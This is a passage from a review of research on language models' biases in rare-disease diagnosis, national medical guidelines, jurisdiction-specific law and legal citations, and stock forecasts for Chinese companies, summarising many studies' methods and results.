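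Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prevalence from that of text frequency. They couldn't measure how often each disease appeared in the models' training data, so they used the number of patients with that disease in Phenopacket Store as a substitute. When they compared less-rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of patients there, 95% of the difference in per-disease accuracy remained. They also paired each less-rare disease with the ultra-rare one closest to it in number of patients, and the difference was 107% of its original size.

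These results are only weak evidence that text frequency explains little of the gap, because the number of patients in the collection is a poor substitute for text frequency. A disease can appear in thousands of articles but have only a few patients in the collection, whose contents depend heavily on one curator's choices. The second analysis also had only 13 pairs, so it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 12 percentage points. The researchers accept that they have not isolated an effect of prevalence.

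Other evidence suggests that accuracy depends on how much has been written about a disease. Jiang and colleagues report that the RareArena paper, which used a large set of published case reports, found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but varied with how often PubMed, an index of medical papers, mentioned them. Jiang's team replies that a set built from published reports includes only diseases that someone has written about, whatever their prevalence. This is a reason not to generalise the finding about prevalence, but it does not explain the link with PubMed mentions.

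In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested models without using patient cases. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, for the main features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases. The descriptions matched expert databases about equally well for more and less prevalent diseases. The researchers conclude that models do not simply mirror how often a disease appears on the web, but this goes too far because they measured prevalence, not web frequency. The descriptions were also poor throughout, with a typical overlap of less than 10% with the databases' lists of features, which leaves little room for a difference between more and less prevalent diseases.

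In the same study, the researchers also gave the models' disease descriptions to LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient, and Claude's worked as well as those from Orphanet. But when asked to diagnose the same patients directly, the models rarely included the correct disease in their first ten answers for more than 10% of them. The weights evidently contained some of the necessary knowledge, but the models failed to use it. Overshadowing would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary difficulty in recalling one name among thousands, since LIRICAL checks every disease in its database while a model has to generate the right name itself.

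### Adding cases to the training data

The clearest evidence that training text matters comes from experiments that change it. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RareLens, trained an open model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. They used other language models to write the synthetic cases from databases of each disease's known features. The published cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%.

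To measure the effect, the team trained smaller models with and without the synthetic cases. The synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had no published cases in the training set, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy also rose steadily as the team increased the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. A model trained only on synthetic cases (39.1%) did about as well as one trained only on published cases (37.6%).

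Adding the cases did not change how rare the diseases were in the population, so prevalence cannot explain the improvement. Some of the models' errors must therefore have come from having too little text about these diseases. The experiment does not show whether the new cases supplied missing information or helped the models recall facts they already knew instead of more popular ones. Models also improved on some diseases that the synthetic cases did not cover, so part of the benefit may have come from practice at diagnosis in general.

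### When a low rank is sound

A model may be right to rank a rare disease low. As in the earlier two-diagnosis example, the mistake is to rank diseases by how often they appear in text instead of by how many patients have them.

Tests made up only of rare diseases cannot show whether a model weighs them correctly against common ones. In Phenopacket Store, patients with ultra-rare diseases outnumber those with less-rare ones by four to one, the reverse of what prevalence would suggest. Even a model with perfectly accurate prevalence figures would do worse on the ultra-rare group when the findings were ambiguous. Jiang's retrieval program ignores prevalence, which helps to explain its steady accuracy but would lead it to suggest far too many rare diseases in an ordinary clinic.

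The problem of false alarms is clearer in *RareLens*, which included patients without rare diseases. Its screening model used only what a doctor would know at the first visit. It caught 77.8% of rare-disease patients and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease, but that share was high partly because rare-disease patients made up 27% of the dataset. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a rare disease, the same model would correctly flag about 39 and wrongly flag about 62, so only 39% of its warnings would be right.

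Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) argue in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* that a common disease should often stay at the top of the list of possible diagnoses, with the rare one included to guide the next step. They note that pulmonary legionellosis usually looks like flu or ordinary pneumonia. A doctor may reasonably consider flu first, but has to think of legionellosis to order the test for it.

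The appropriate rank for a rare disease also changes as test results arrive. In the RareLens test, GPT-5 put the correct rare disease first for 57.1% of patients at the first visit and for 81.0% once it had laboratory and imaging results. A low rank at the first visit is therefore weak evidence of bias. A rank that stays low after a decisive test is more worrying, so experiments are needed on how models update from patient evidence.

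### Search and specialist tools

Developers can prompt a large model with diseases it might overlook instead of retraining it. Schumacher and colleagues trained a small model to suggest up to five rare diseases from a conversation about symptoms, and gave its suggestions to GPT-4o. The correct disease then appeared among GPT-4o's top five diagnoses for 74.4% of conversations, up from 56.8%. It came first for 33.1%, up from 28.7%, so the suggestions mostly added the disease to the list without moving it to the top. When the suggestions came from another GPT-4o prompt instead, the results got slightly worse, so the improvement depended on knowledge from outside GPT-4o. The same simulator produced the training and test conversations, so the gain may be smaller with real patients.

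*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes DeepRare, a group of cooperating language-model agents with more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date medical sources. DeepRare put the correct diagnosis first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for physicians, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*. This advantage may not carry over to every hospital. When the RaDaR team ran DeepRare on records from three Chinese hospitals, it trailed their own model by 21 to 35 percentage points. They attribute part of the gap to DeepRare's conversion of notes into standard terms, which can lose or distort important details.

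RaDaR also did worse without the full notes. At one hospital, its first five diagnoses included the correct disease for 66.9% of patients when it read the notes, but for only 35.1% when it received a list of standard terms. Jiang's test supplied only such lists, so the low scores on it may partly reflect missing detail. Traditional rare-disease software is built for such lists, and *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that it still outperformed language models on 5,213 published cases recorded in that format.

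RareLens combines the answers of several language models and learns how much weight to give each. It ranked the correct disease first for 65.5% of patients at the first visit and for 88.4% after test results, about eight percentage points more than GPT-5 at both stages. Many of its cases come from published reports, which may have been in the underlying models' training data.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR helps doctors. They randomly assigned 84 physicians to diagnose five cases each using an internet search, either alone or with RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, those with RaDaR were right in 49.4% of cases and the others in 28.0%. But the physicians with RaDaR also reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, and patients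 with rare diseases already wait years for an answer.

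## Medical guidelines: American recommendations as the default

Health authorities and medical societies publish clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on common situations. The recommended test or treatment for the same disease often differs between countries. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* compared the G7 countries' advice on screening for bowel cancer. The recommended starting ages and tests differed, although the countries relied on shared international evidence. A model trained on much more text about one country's guidelines may give that country's advice to doctors everywhere.

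### Thirty cases on which guidelines conflict

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested this on imaging of the brain and spine. Two radiologists searched cases at Lille University Hospital for situations where an American society and a French, British, Canadian or European one gave conflicting advice. The societies could disagree about whether to scan the patient, which scan to use, when to do it or which technical settings to choose. The team then wrote 30 vignettes, or short descriptions of invented patients. In spring 2025 they gave these to OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

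When national guidelines conflict, both can be sound. Bazerbachi's medical thesis, *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (2026), gives the example of a suspected ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood. France's health authority recommends an MRI, while the American College of Radiology recommends a CT without contrast dye. MRI detects these strokes better, but CT is faster, cheaper and easier to get. French doctors usually want to see the stroke on MRI before they treat it, while American doctors mainly use the scan to rule out other causes, such as bleeding, as quickly as possible. A French doctor who follows the American advice will order a reasonable test that does not fit the way the hospital treats strokes.

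Other conflicts are matters of law. French law requires a further test to confirm brain death even when an examination has already established it, whereas American law requires one only if the examination is inconclusive. French malpractice law also judges doctors by what a reasonable clinician working in France would do. A model's answer is therefore wrong in these cases if it conflicts with the local rule, even though it may be good advice elsewhere.

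### What the models recommended

When the prompt named no guideline, each of the three models gave the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. A second run a day later gave similar results. When the questions were in French, o3 still gave the American recommendation in 26 cases, DeepSeek in 25 and Mistral in 24. The American answer might be a fair guess for a question in English with no location, but a question in French is unlikely to come from an American hospital. Language affected these answers much less than it affected models' answers about China's government.

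The researchers then told the models which guideline to use, for example the New Orleans criteria for head scans. They also tried two remedies, letting the model search the web and attaching the full guideline as a PDF. The table shows how often the answers followed the named guideline.

| Model | Origin of guideline | Named only (%) | With web search (%) | With full text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
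| o3 | US | 76.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| o3 | Other | 36.7 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Mistral Large | US | 80.0 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| Mistral Large | Other | 30.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | US | 86.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Other | 30.0 | 50.0 | 86.7 |

Web search helped o3 most and DeepSeek least. DeepSeek's correct answers rose from nine to 15, which the researchers did not count as an improvement. The full text worked better for every model. The paper's abstract puts accuracy with the full text above 90% for all the models, but only o3 exceeded that figure across all guidelines, and none did on guidelines from outside the United States.

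The researchers tested both remedies on the companies' websites but sent the plain prompts through a programming interface. Other differences between the website and interface versions of each product may explain part of the gain.

The researchers later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. When no guideline was named, it followed the American guideline in 19 of 30 cases, the other country's in none, and neither in 11. When told to use a guideline from outside the United States, it succeeded once in 30 attempts. Medical training did not remove the preference for American advice, and the researchers suspect that it contributed, because much of the training text was American.

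### Missing or displaced knowledge

As with rare diseases, a model may lack the less common knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but still give the more common answer. The results suggest some of both. When no guideline was named, each model could have followed the non-American guideline in at most three of the 30 cases. Naming that guideline raised the number to between nine and 11. So in at least six cases per model, naming the guideline seems to have been enough to elicit an answer that the model would not otherwise have given.

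Including the full text in the prompt added another 15 to 17 correct answers per model. The text may have supplied missing information or prompted the models to use information they already had. Researchers could test this by asking the models what each guideline recommends, without describing a patient.

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that comes close to this. They took 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, most of them from nine countries and regions. For each recommendation, they used a language model to write a conversation in which a doctor applied it. Eight models then had to identify the recommendation in the full conversation and name its source guideline. In a separate task, the researchers cut the conversation off before the doctor's advice and checked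 whether the models' own advice matched it.

The models identified between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. This gap is weak evidence that they knew many guidelines without applying them, because the recommendation was already in the conversation and a model could find it by reading carefully. A model that failed to follow a recommendation may also have been following another country's guideline.

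GPT-5 gave the correct guideline title for 29.7% of the recommendations, and no other model exceeded 13.3%. A model might therefore have learned a French recommendation without learning that it is French. Instructing the model to follow the French guideline would then help little, even though it has the knowledge it needs.

### An inferred cause

Bazerbachi and colleagues write that the main cause is "almost certainly" an imbalance in the training data. They had to infer this because the developers do not publish that data. As indirect evidence, they cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines from various countries. American research accounted for 30.6% of the citations, and no other country reached 15%. Medical writing may therefore spread American findings even when the writers are not American.

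American, French and Chinese models gave similar results, so one company's decisions are unlikely to be responsible. Post-training could still contribute, since it can also tilt models towards American norms. The study included no Chinese guidelines, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek would favour them. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek-R1 at naming guidelines from most places but not from mainland China, which suggests that a developer's choice of data has some effect. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving a model extra training on one country's guidelines, in an experiment like the one on Chinese state media.

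The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 90% figure comes from only 30 cases, so its margin of error runs from 74% to 97%. The researchers chose cases in which guidelines conflict, and such conflicts are unusually common in neuroradiology. In ordinary use, French doctors would therefore get unsuitable advice much less often than this.

Following a local guideline does not guarantee a better result for the patient. Bazerbachi and colleagues mention a study in Kenya in which doctors made fewer errors with a language model's support, even when its advice did not strictly match local guidelines. A later randomised trial of essentially the same system found that it improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

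### Newer models

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, is the closest test of newer general models. The team used BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for doctors with separate American and international editions. They found differences between the editions on 82 topics and turned them into 731 scenarios, each with an American and an international version. They then gave the scenarios to seven Gemini models, stating the patient's region in the prompt.

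One scenario describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. British guidance recommends routinely offering one only when the risk reaches 10%. Doctors can defend either choice, since the American rule gives the drug to more people who would have stayed well without it, while the British rule leaves out some who will fall ill.

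On average, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and left the American ones almost unchanged. Supplying the matching edition raised the international scores by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. Because some gap remained, part of the original difference may come from international rules that are harder to apply, such as the British one, which requires a risk calculation.

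The models sometimes included British details, such as the emergency number 999, while applying American criteria. A doctor in London could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

The smaller gap does not show that the problem has shrunk since 2025. The Google team stated the region in every prompt, and the international edition draws partly on American guidelines, so the two editions overlap. The team tested only Google's smaller models and used Gemini models to write the scenarios and grade the answers. They had checked the grader against doctors' ratings, but not on these regional scenarios. The team still found a preference for American advice in 2026 models, across many more areas of medicine.

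Older guidance can similarly displace newer guidance. On 630 scenarios about recently revised American recommendations, the models averaged 70.9% and often gave outdated advice. Giving them the updated text raised the average by 15.0 points. Some of these errors must come from missing knowledge, since a model cannot have learned a rule that appeared after its training.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) cites two further studies. In one, ChatGPT could not reliably match bowel cancer screening advice to the user's country. In the other, medical models defaulted to Western treatments for African patients, although about 80% of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. The second is weaker evidence of bias, because a remedy's popularity does not show that it works.

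### A preference for one heart-valve procedure

Models can also favour one treatment over another within a single country. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave nine models the records of 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre. All had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The models had to choose between replacing the valve in open surgery and using a catheter to pass a new one through a blood vessel. The hospital's specialists had chosen the catheter for 56 patients and surgery for 24.

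The researchers divided each model's rate of catheter recommendations by the specialists' rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model recommended the catheter more often than the specialists did. With the original medical reports, the ratio was well above 1 for all but one model and reached 1.51. Adding a summary of the European guideline to the reports made little difference for most models. Replacing the reports with short case summaries written by physicians helped more, and the models generally did best with both changes. The ratios then ranged from 0.46 to 1.23, so at least one model now favoured surgery, recommending the catheter less than half as often as the specialists did.

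The cause of the preference is unknown. Roeschl and colleagues call it "conceivable" that the models' training data contained more about the catheter procedure than about surgery, but they did not test this. Misread records are another possible cause. PaLM 2, an older Google model, recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man at low surgical risk because it wrongly attributed severe frailty and earlier heart surgery to him, both of which favour that procedure. The improvement with case summaries fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that defaults to the treatment most common in its training data when it fails to find the relevant facts in a long report. Most of the models in the study are now several generations old.

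### Supplying the right guideline

Attaching the guideline was the most effective remedy in both the imaging study and Google's study. In Google's main test, which was based on American guidance, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% unaided, 92.4% with the full document and 96.2% with only the relevant section. When given the full document, the model sometimes applied rules meant for other kinds of patients.

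The model can also fail to choose the right document. When it picked up to five titles from a catalogue of 354, it included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions about an uncertain diagnosis. Supplying the wrong country's edition pushed scores below those of models given no document. Web search carries the same risk because it may return American pages for a patient in another country. A hospital can reduce that risk by keeping its own collection of local guidelines and having the model search only those.

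## Law: which country's rules a model assumes, and where it errs most

A tenant in Sydney who asks a model how long a landlord may keep a deposit can get a wrong answer in two ways. If the question does not say where the tenant lives, the model may default to California and describe Californian law correctly. Adding "in Sydney" should correct that default, but the model may still misstate the law of New South Wales, because naming the place does not make it more accurate about that law. Researchers suspect that this second kind of error is most common for laws that few people write about.

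### The country a model assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models describe by default, using 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed every sign of a country and wrote each prompt in English and in Chinese. Four models from American companies and three from Chinese companies answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. An annotator recorded which country's rules each answer described, without seeing which model had written it. A second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 answers.

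The table leaves out the "helpful" condition, whose results were broadly similar to those with no instruction. The last column includes both answers that compared several countries and answers that kept to general principles.

| Instruction | Models from | Prompt language | US rules (%) | China's rules (%) | No single country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 |
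| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 56.3 |
| None | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 74.4 |
| None | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 36.7 |
| One answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| One answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 40.4 |
| One answer | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| One answer | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 47.2 |

Across all seven models, 74.5% of the single answers to English prompts described American rules, and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts described Chinese rules. The Chinese models chose American rules for English prompts even more often than the American models did, so the developer's country does not explain this pattern. Language had a much larger effect here than in the neuroradiology study, where most answers stayed American even when the questions were in French.

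The 74.5% figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use. When models were not told to give one answer, most of their replies to English prompts did not commit to one country's rules, which is the safer response. But the prompts read like encyclopedia headings and invite a general overview. A model may commit more readily when a user asks a specific question, such as how much notice a landlord must give.

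China was also a better guess for the Chinese prompts than the United States was for the English ones, because the Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Both guesses are wrong for people who live abroad and ask in their first language. English speakers outside the United States can also get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh cite a trade magazine's report of accountants correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

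### Measuring the lean towards American answers

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on LocQA, a benchmark of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. The questions name no place, and the researchers collected the correct answers for 49 places. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model replied that the United States Constitution was signed on September 17, 1787, whereas France's current constitution dates from 1958.

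An American answer can also be correct elsewhere by coincidence. The benchmark gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesia, for example, as in the United States. The researchers therefore measured US bias as

B = P(observed) − P(expected)

P(observed) is the share of a model's answers that included the American value. P(expected) is the share of correct local answers that happen to match that value. The researchers averaged B across the 11 languages other than English. Across all models, the American value appeared in 50% of answers, against an expected 26%, so B was 0.24. It ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

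The measure counts any answer that includes the American value, so a score of 0.24 does not mean that a quarter of the answers were wrong. In 17.5% of answers, models gave the correct local value and added the American one unprompted, for example by listing the American telephone code after the Korean one. In another 8.7%, they chose an option that applies in the United States and in only some of the countries where the question's language is spoken. For example, they answered a question in Spanish with the emergency number 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number. Models replaced the local value with the American one in only 6.5% of answers.

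Post-training seems to cause part of this bias. In every model family the researchers compared, versions trained to follow instructions had a higher B than versions without that training. They also listed more answers per question, and the models that added the most answers tended to have the largest increase in B. Developers may have taught their models to offer several possibilities, and the models often include the United States among them. The pretraining corpus may explain why they choose that country, but the study did not test this.

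The three questions in LocQA's law category had the lowest bias, at 0.05, but this is weak evidence that models are careful about law. Two are yes-or-no questions, about jaywalking fines and pepper spray, and the American answer to the three questions was also correct outside the US 54% of the time, which left less room for bias. Other legal rules, such as the drinking age and parental leave, fall under "State and Country", where the bias was 0.30.

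Among countries that share a language, models favoured the larger ones, such as France over Haiti and Mali. This may be a reasonable assumption, because a question in French is more likely to come from France than from Mali. Neither study recorded where real users live, so neither can show how far the models' defaults differ from the actual mix of users. Even when assuming France is reasonable, it gives a user in Mali the wrong law. A model could avoid this error by asking where the user lives.

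### Famous courts and cases

Research on the accuracy gap began with the United States alone. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts. They asked four models from 2023 questions such as which court had decided a case and who had written the opinion. The models hallucinated, giving fluent but false answers, at rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

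Models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court, more about the appeals courts and the most about the district courts. When asked to name the court that heard a case, GPT-4 was always right for Supreme Court cases but failed on 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district cases. Part of this pattern comes from the difficulty of the questions. The citation in each question revealed the level of the court, so a Supreme Court case had only one possible answer, while an appeals case had 13 and a district case had 94.

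Comparing cases from the same court avoids this problem. Among Supreme Court cases, models made fewer errors about those more central in the legal citation network. For three of the four models, accuracy improved sharply among roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. Models erred most often on the oldest and newest cases, and least often on those from 1953 to 1969.

The results for appeals courts show a less clear pattern. Models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on three circuits in the north-east. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation is a poor guide to how well models know its cases. The number of cases does not fully explain the results either. The Ninth Circuit handles the most, but models also did well on the First, which is small.

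### The same problems in three cities

Comparing countries is harder, because their statutes differ in length, subject and structure. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) used functionalism, a method from comparative law that examines how different legal systems solve the same practical problem. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, divided equally among housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each as a short scenario with no local terms, then set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

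Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer the question, cite the exact provision and summarise it. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and kept the most common response. Two lawyers then compared the summary with the provision. A slightly wrong reference counted as a minor error, as when one answer correctly gave California's 21-day limit for returning a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. A summary that did not match the provision counted as a major error. For example, an answer for Sydney about defendants who flee cited an unrelated section on parole.

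| City | Any error (%) | Major errors (%) | Any error, housing (%) | Any error, employment (%) | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 | 55 | 43 | 37 |
| London | 55 | 37 | 61 | 48 | 78 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 | 79 | 41 | 62 |

Major errors were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Every prompt named the city, and the laws that models cited most often were local, so assuming the wrong country's law is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The order of the cities varied by model. GPT-4o did worst on London, with major errors in 40% of its answers, compared with 38% for Sydney and 13% for Los Angeles.

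The source of the problems may have favoured Los Angeles. Most people who post on that forum are American, so their problems may fit American law more closely. The models may also have trained on the original posts and their replies. If so, that would be an effect of training data, but the gap would be larger for these questions than for questions first asked in Sydney.

### Thin records or harder law?

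Curran and colleagues suspect that models know less about the law of smaller places because there is less text about it. They could not inspect the training data, and other differences between the cities might explain the gap. For example, California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may make the right provision easier to find. But this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the London answers cited more laws than the Sydney answers and still contained fewer errors.

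The results within Sydney are better evidence that thin records explain the errors. The Fair Work Act, which covers employment across Australia, appeared in 33 answers, and 39% were wrong. The Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, appeared in 32, and all were wrong. Models did worse on housing than on employment in every city, by 37 percentage points in Sydney, 12 in Los Angeles and 13 in London. On employment, they did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles. However, each combination of city and topic has only 75 answers, and nobody measured how much text existed about either act.

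In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three free models on two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Asked which article governs a given matter, the models were right for 94% to 100% of the GDPR questions but only 7% to 40% of the Saudi ones. Asking in Arabic or in English made little difference. The difficulty of the task does not easily explain the gap, because the Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a blind guess was more likely to be right for the Saudi law.

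The wrong answers also look more like patchy knowledge of the Saudi law than knowledge overshadowing, in which the better-known GDPR would displace it. The models were asked 15 times for the Saudi article on a right that exists only in the GDPR, and they never gave the GDPR's article number. When they were wrong, they often cited one of a few Saudi articles, such as Article 13, or an article close to the right one. But the study is small. Free-tier limits let Alrajeh collect only 372 of the 720 planned answers, 55 of them from Gemini.

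Recency is harder to rule out. Saudi Arabia issued its law in 2021 and amended it in 2023, while the GDPR dates from 2016, so people have had longer to write about the GDPR. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) found no decline in accuracy on more recent Taiwanese exam questions, from 2020 to 2024. But they note that examiners tend to avoid recently amended laws, so the result does not show that models keep up with changes. They also cite a test on China's criminal code in which models applied outdated rules after amendments.

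The Taiwanese exams contain evidence that models err both when they have seen little text about a law and when the law is harder to apply. All 13 models failed 290 of the 16,493 multiple-choice questions. These questions covered 149 statutes, most of them little known, such as the act that governs the National Palace Museum. Others required several steps of reasoning. In one, a father gave one son money to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a business, then died. Only the business gift counts as an advance on the inheritance, so the sons receive different shares of the remaining cash. Eleven models split the cash equally, a mistake that more text about Taiwan might not have prevented.

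A small model trained on Taiwanese text cited the right statutes for criminal cases more often than any other model tested, but its rate was only 9.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 5.7%, even though it scored 81.0% on the multiple-choice questions and the small model scored 44.9%. *TW-LegalBench* suggests that the small model had memorised court judgments. This supports the training-data explanation, but the models differed in too many other ways for a fair test.

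Error rates also vary with the type of legal source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the models' references to court precedents were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. Someone comparing countries could mistake this gap for a difference in how well models know each country's law. The gap is unlikely to have affected the three-city study much, because only 1.4% of its answers relied on case law.

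Ambiguous questions may also cause errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers may trigger more hallucinations when they use everyday words or start from a popular misconception, but does not measure this. Curran's method reduces the problem by using the same scenario in every city, though ambiguity could still contribute if a scenario leaves out a fact that matters only under English or Australian law.

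### Newer models

Models have improved at citing American cases, but not steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 prompts for court documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

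The newer models cited less famous cases, which are harder to cite correctly, and included more citations in each document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. The median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times in other cases, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A model that cites only famous cases can have a low error rate, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean weaker legal knowledge. These rates are also not comparable with those in *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested models on randomly chosen cases instead of letting them choose which cases to cite.

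All the study's prompts concerned American law, so it cannot show whether the gap between countries has narrowed. Alrajeh's July 2026 results show that a large gap remained in some free models, but they do not cover the strongest paid ones.

### Search and citation checks

Search reduces errors about the law but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial research tools that search legal databases hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also describes how, in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author had relied on a Westlaw AI tool without checking its output.

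Liu and colleagues built an agent that checks citations by searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Using GPT-5, the agent found 82.8% of the errors they had planted in legal documents, while GPT-5 alone found 63.1%. The agent caught most invented cases but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because official page numbers are often available only in paid databases. It also raised many false alarms, as fewer than half of the passages it flagged matched a planted error.

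Gaps in the database caused some of those false alarms. The test included 129 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. The agent wrongly flagged 65.9% of them when it used Qwen3.5 and 24.0% when it used GPT-5. A checker may therefore mistake obscure law for invented law, and search can disadvantage users in poorly documented places even if the model itself has no gap. Free public records reduce this risk. In Canada, the non-profit CanLII provides judgments from all the country's courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001.

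Statutes are easier to check. Alrajeh suggests looking up every cited article in the official text before showing the answer to the user. A model's stated confidence can't replace this check, since it was at least 80% for 91% of the false citations. Repeating the question is more informative, because in the three-city study, responses that recurred more often across the ten runs were much less likely to contain errors. A user without access to a legal database can at least ask again and distrust an answer that changes.

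## Finance: forecasts for Chinese companies and a preference for large ones

Finance researchers can check a model's forecasts for bias by comparing them with later share prices. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) did this for nearly 5,000 Chinese companies in *When LLMs Go Abroad* and found that an American model was more optimistic about the companies, and less accurate, than a Chinese model. They then tested whether the American model had learned too little from Chinese news. Other studies have found that models favour large companies and technology shares, but it is harder to say what the right answer would be in those cases.

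### One set of companies, two models

Cao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and told both models to act as professional financial analysts without using online data. For each company, the models forecast the share price on December 31, 2024, and the earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). They also described the business in 150 to 200 words, and the researchers scored the tone of each description with a standard dictionary of positive and negative financial words. According to the developers, both models' training data ended in mid-2024, so it should not have included the outcomes.

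GPT-4.1's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. The errors in its price forecasts were also 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's, so better information does not explain its optimism.

The paper's averages imply that GPT-4.1 forecast an average price of about 22.0 yuan and DeepSeek about 19.6, while the actual average was 19.3. DeepSeek was nearly right about the group but often far off on individual companies. In conference slides about the paper, also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Zhang (2026) calculates that DeepSeek's average error was 8.8 yuan, more than 40% of its average forecast. An investor would be unwise to rely on either model's price forecasts.

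The earnings errors are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's reported errors were 67.8% larger than DeepSeek's, but the paper's figures imply that DeepSeek's errors averaged about 2.7 yuan per share, when actual earnings averaged only about 0.6. The price result is therefore more reliable evidence that GPT-4.1 was less accurate.

Human investors tend to favour companies from their own country, a habit economists call home bias. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, which Cao and colleagues call "foreign bias". A bias towards a model's home country cannot explain it, because DeepSeek-R1 was less optimistic about Chinese companies in this study, even though it was the more favourable model towards China in the study of state media.

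### News that American outlets missed

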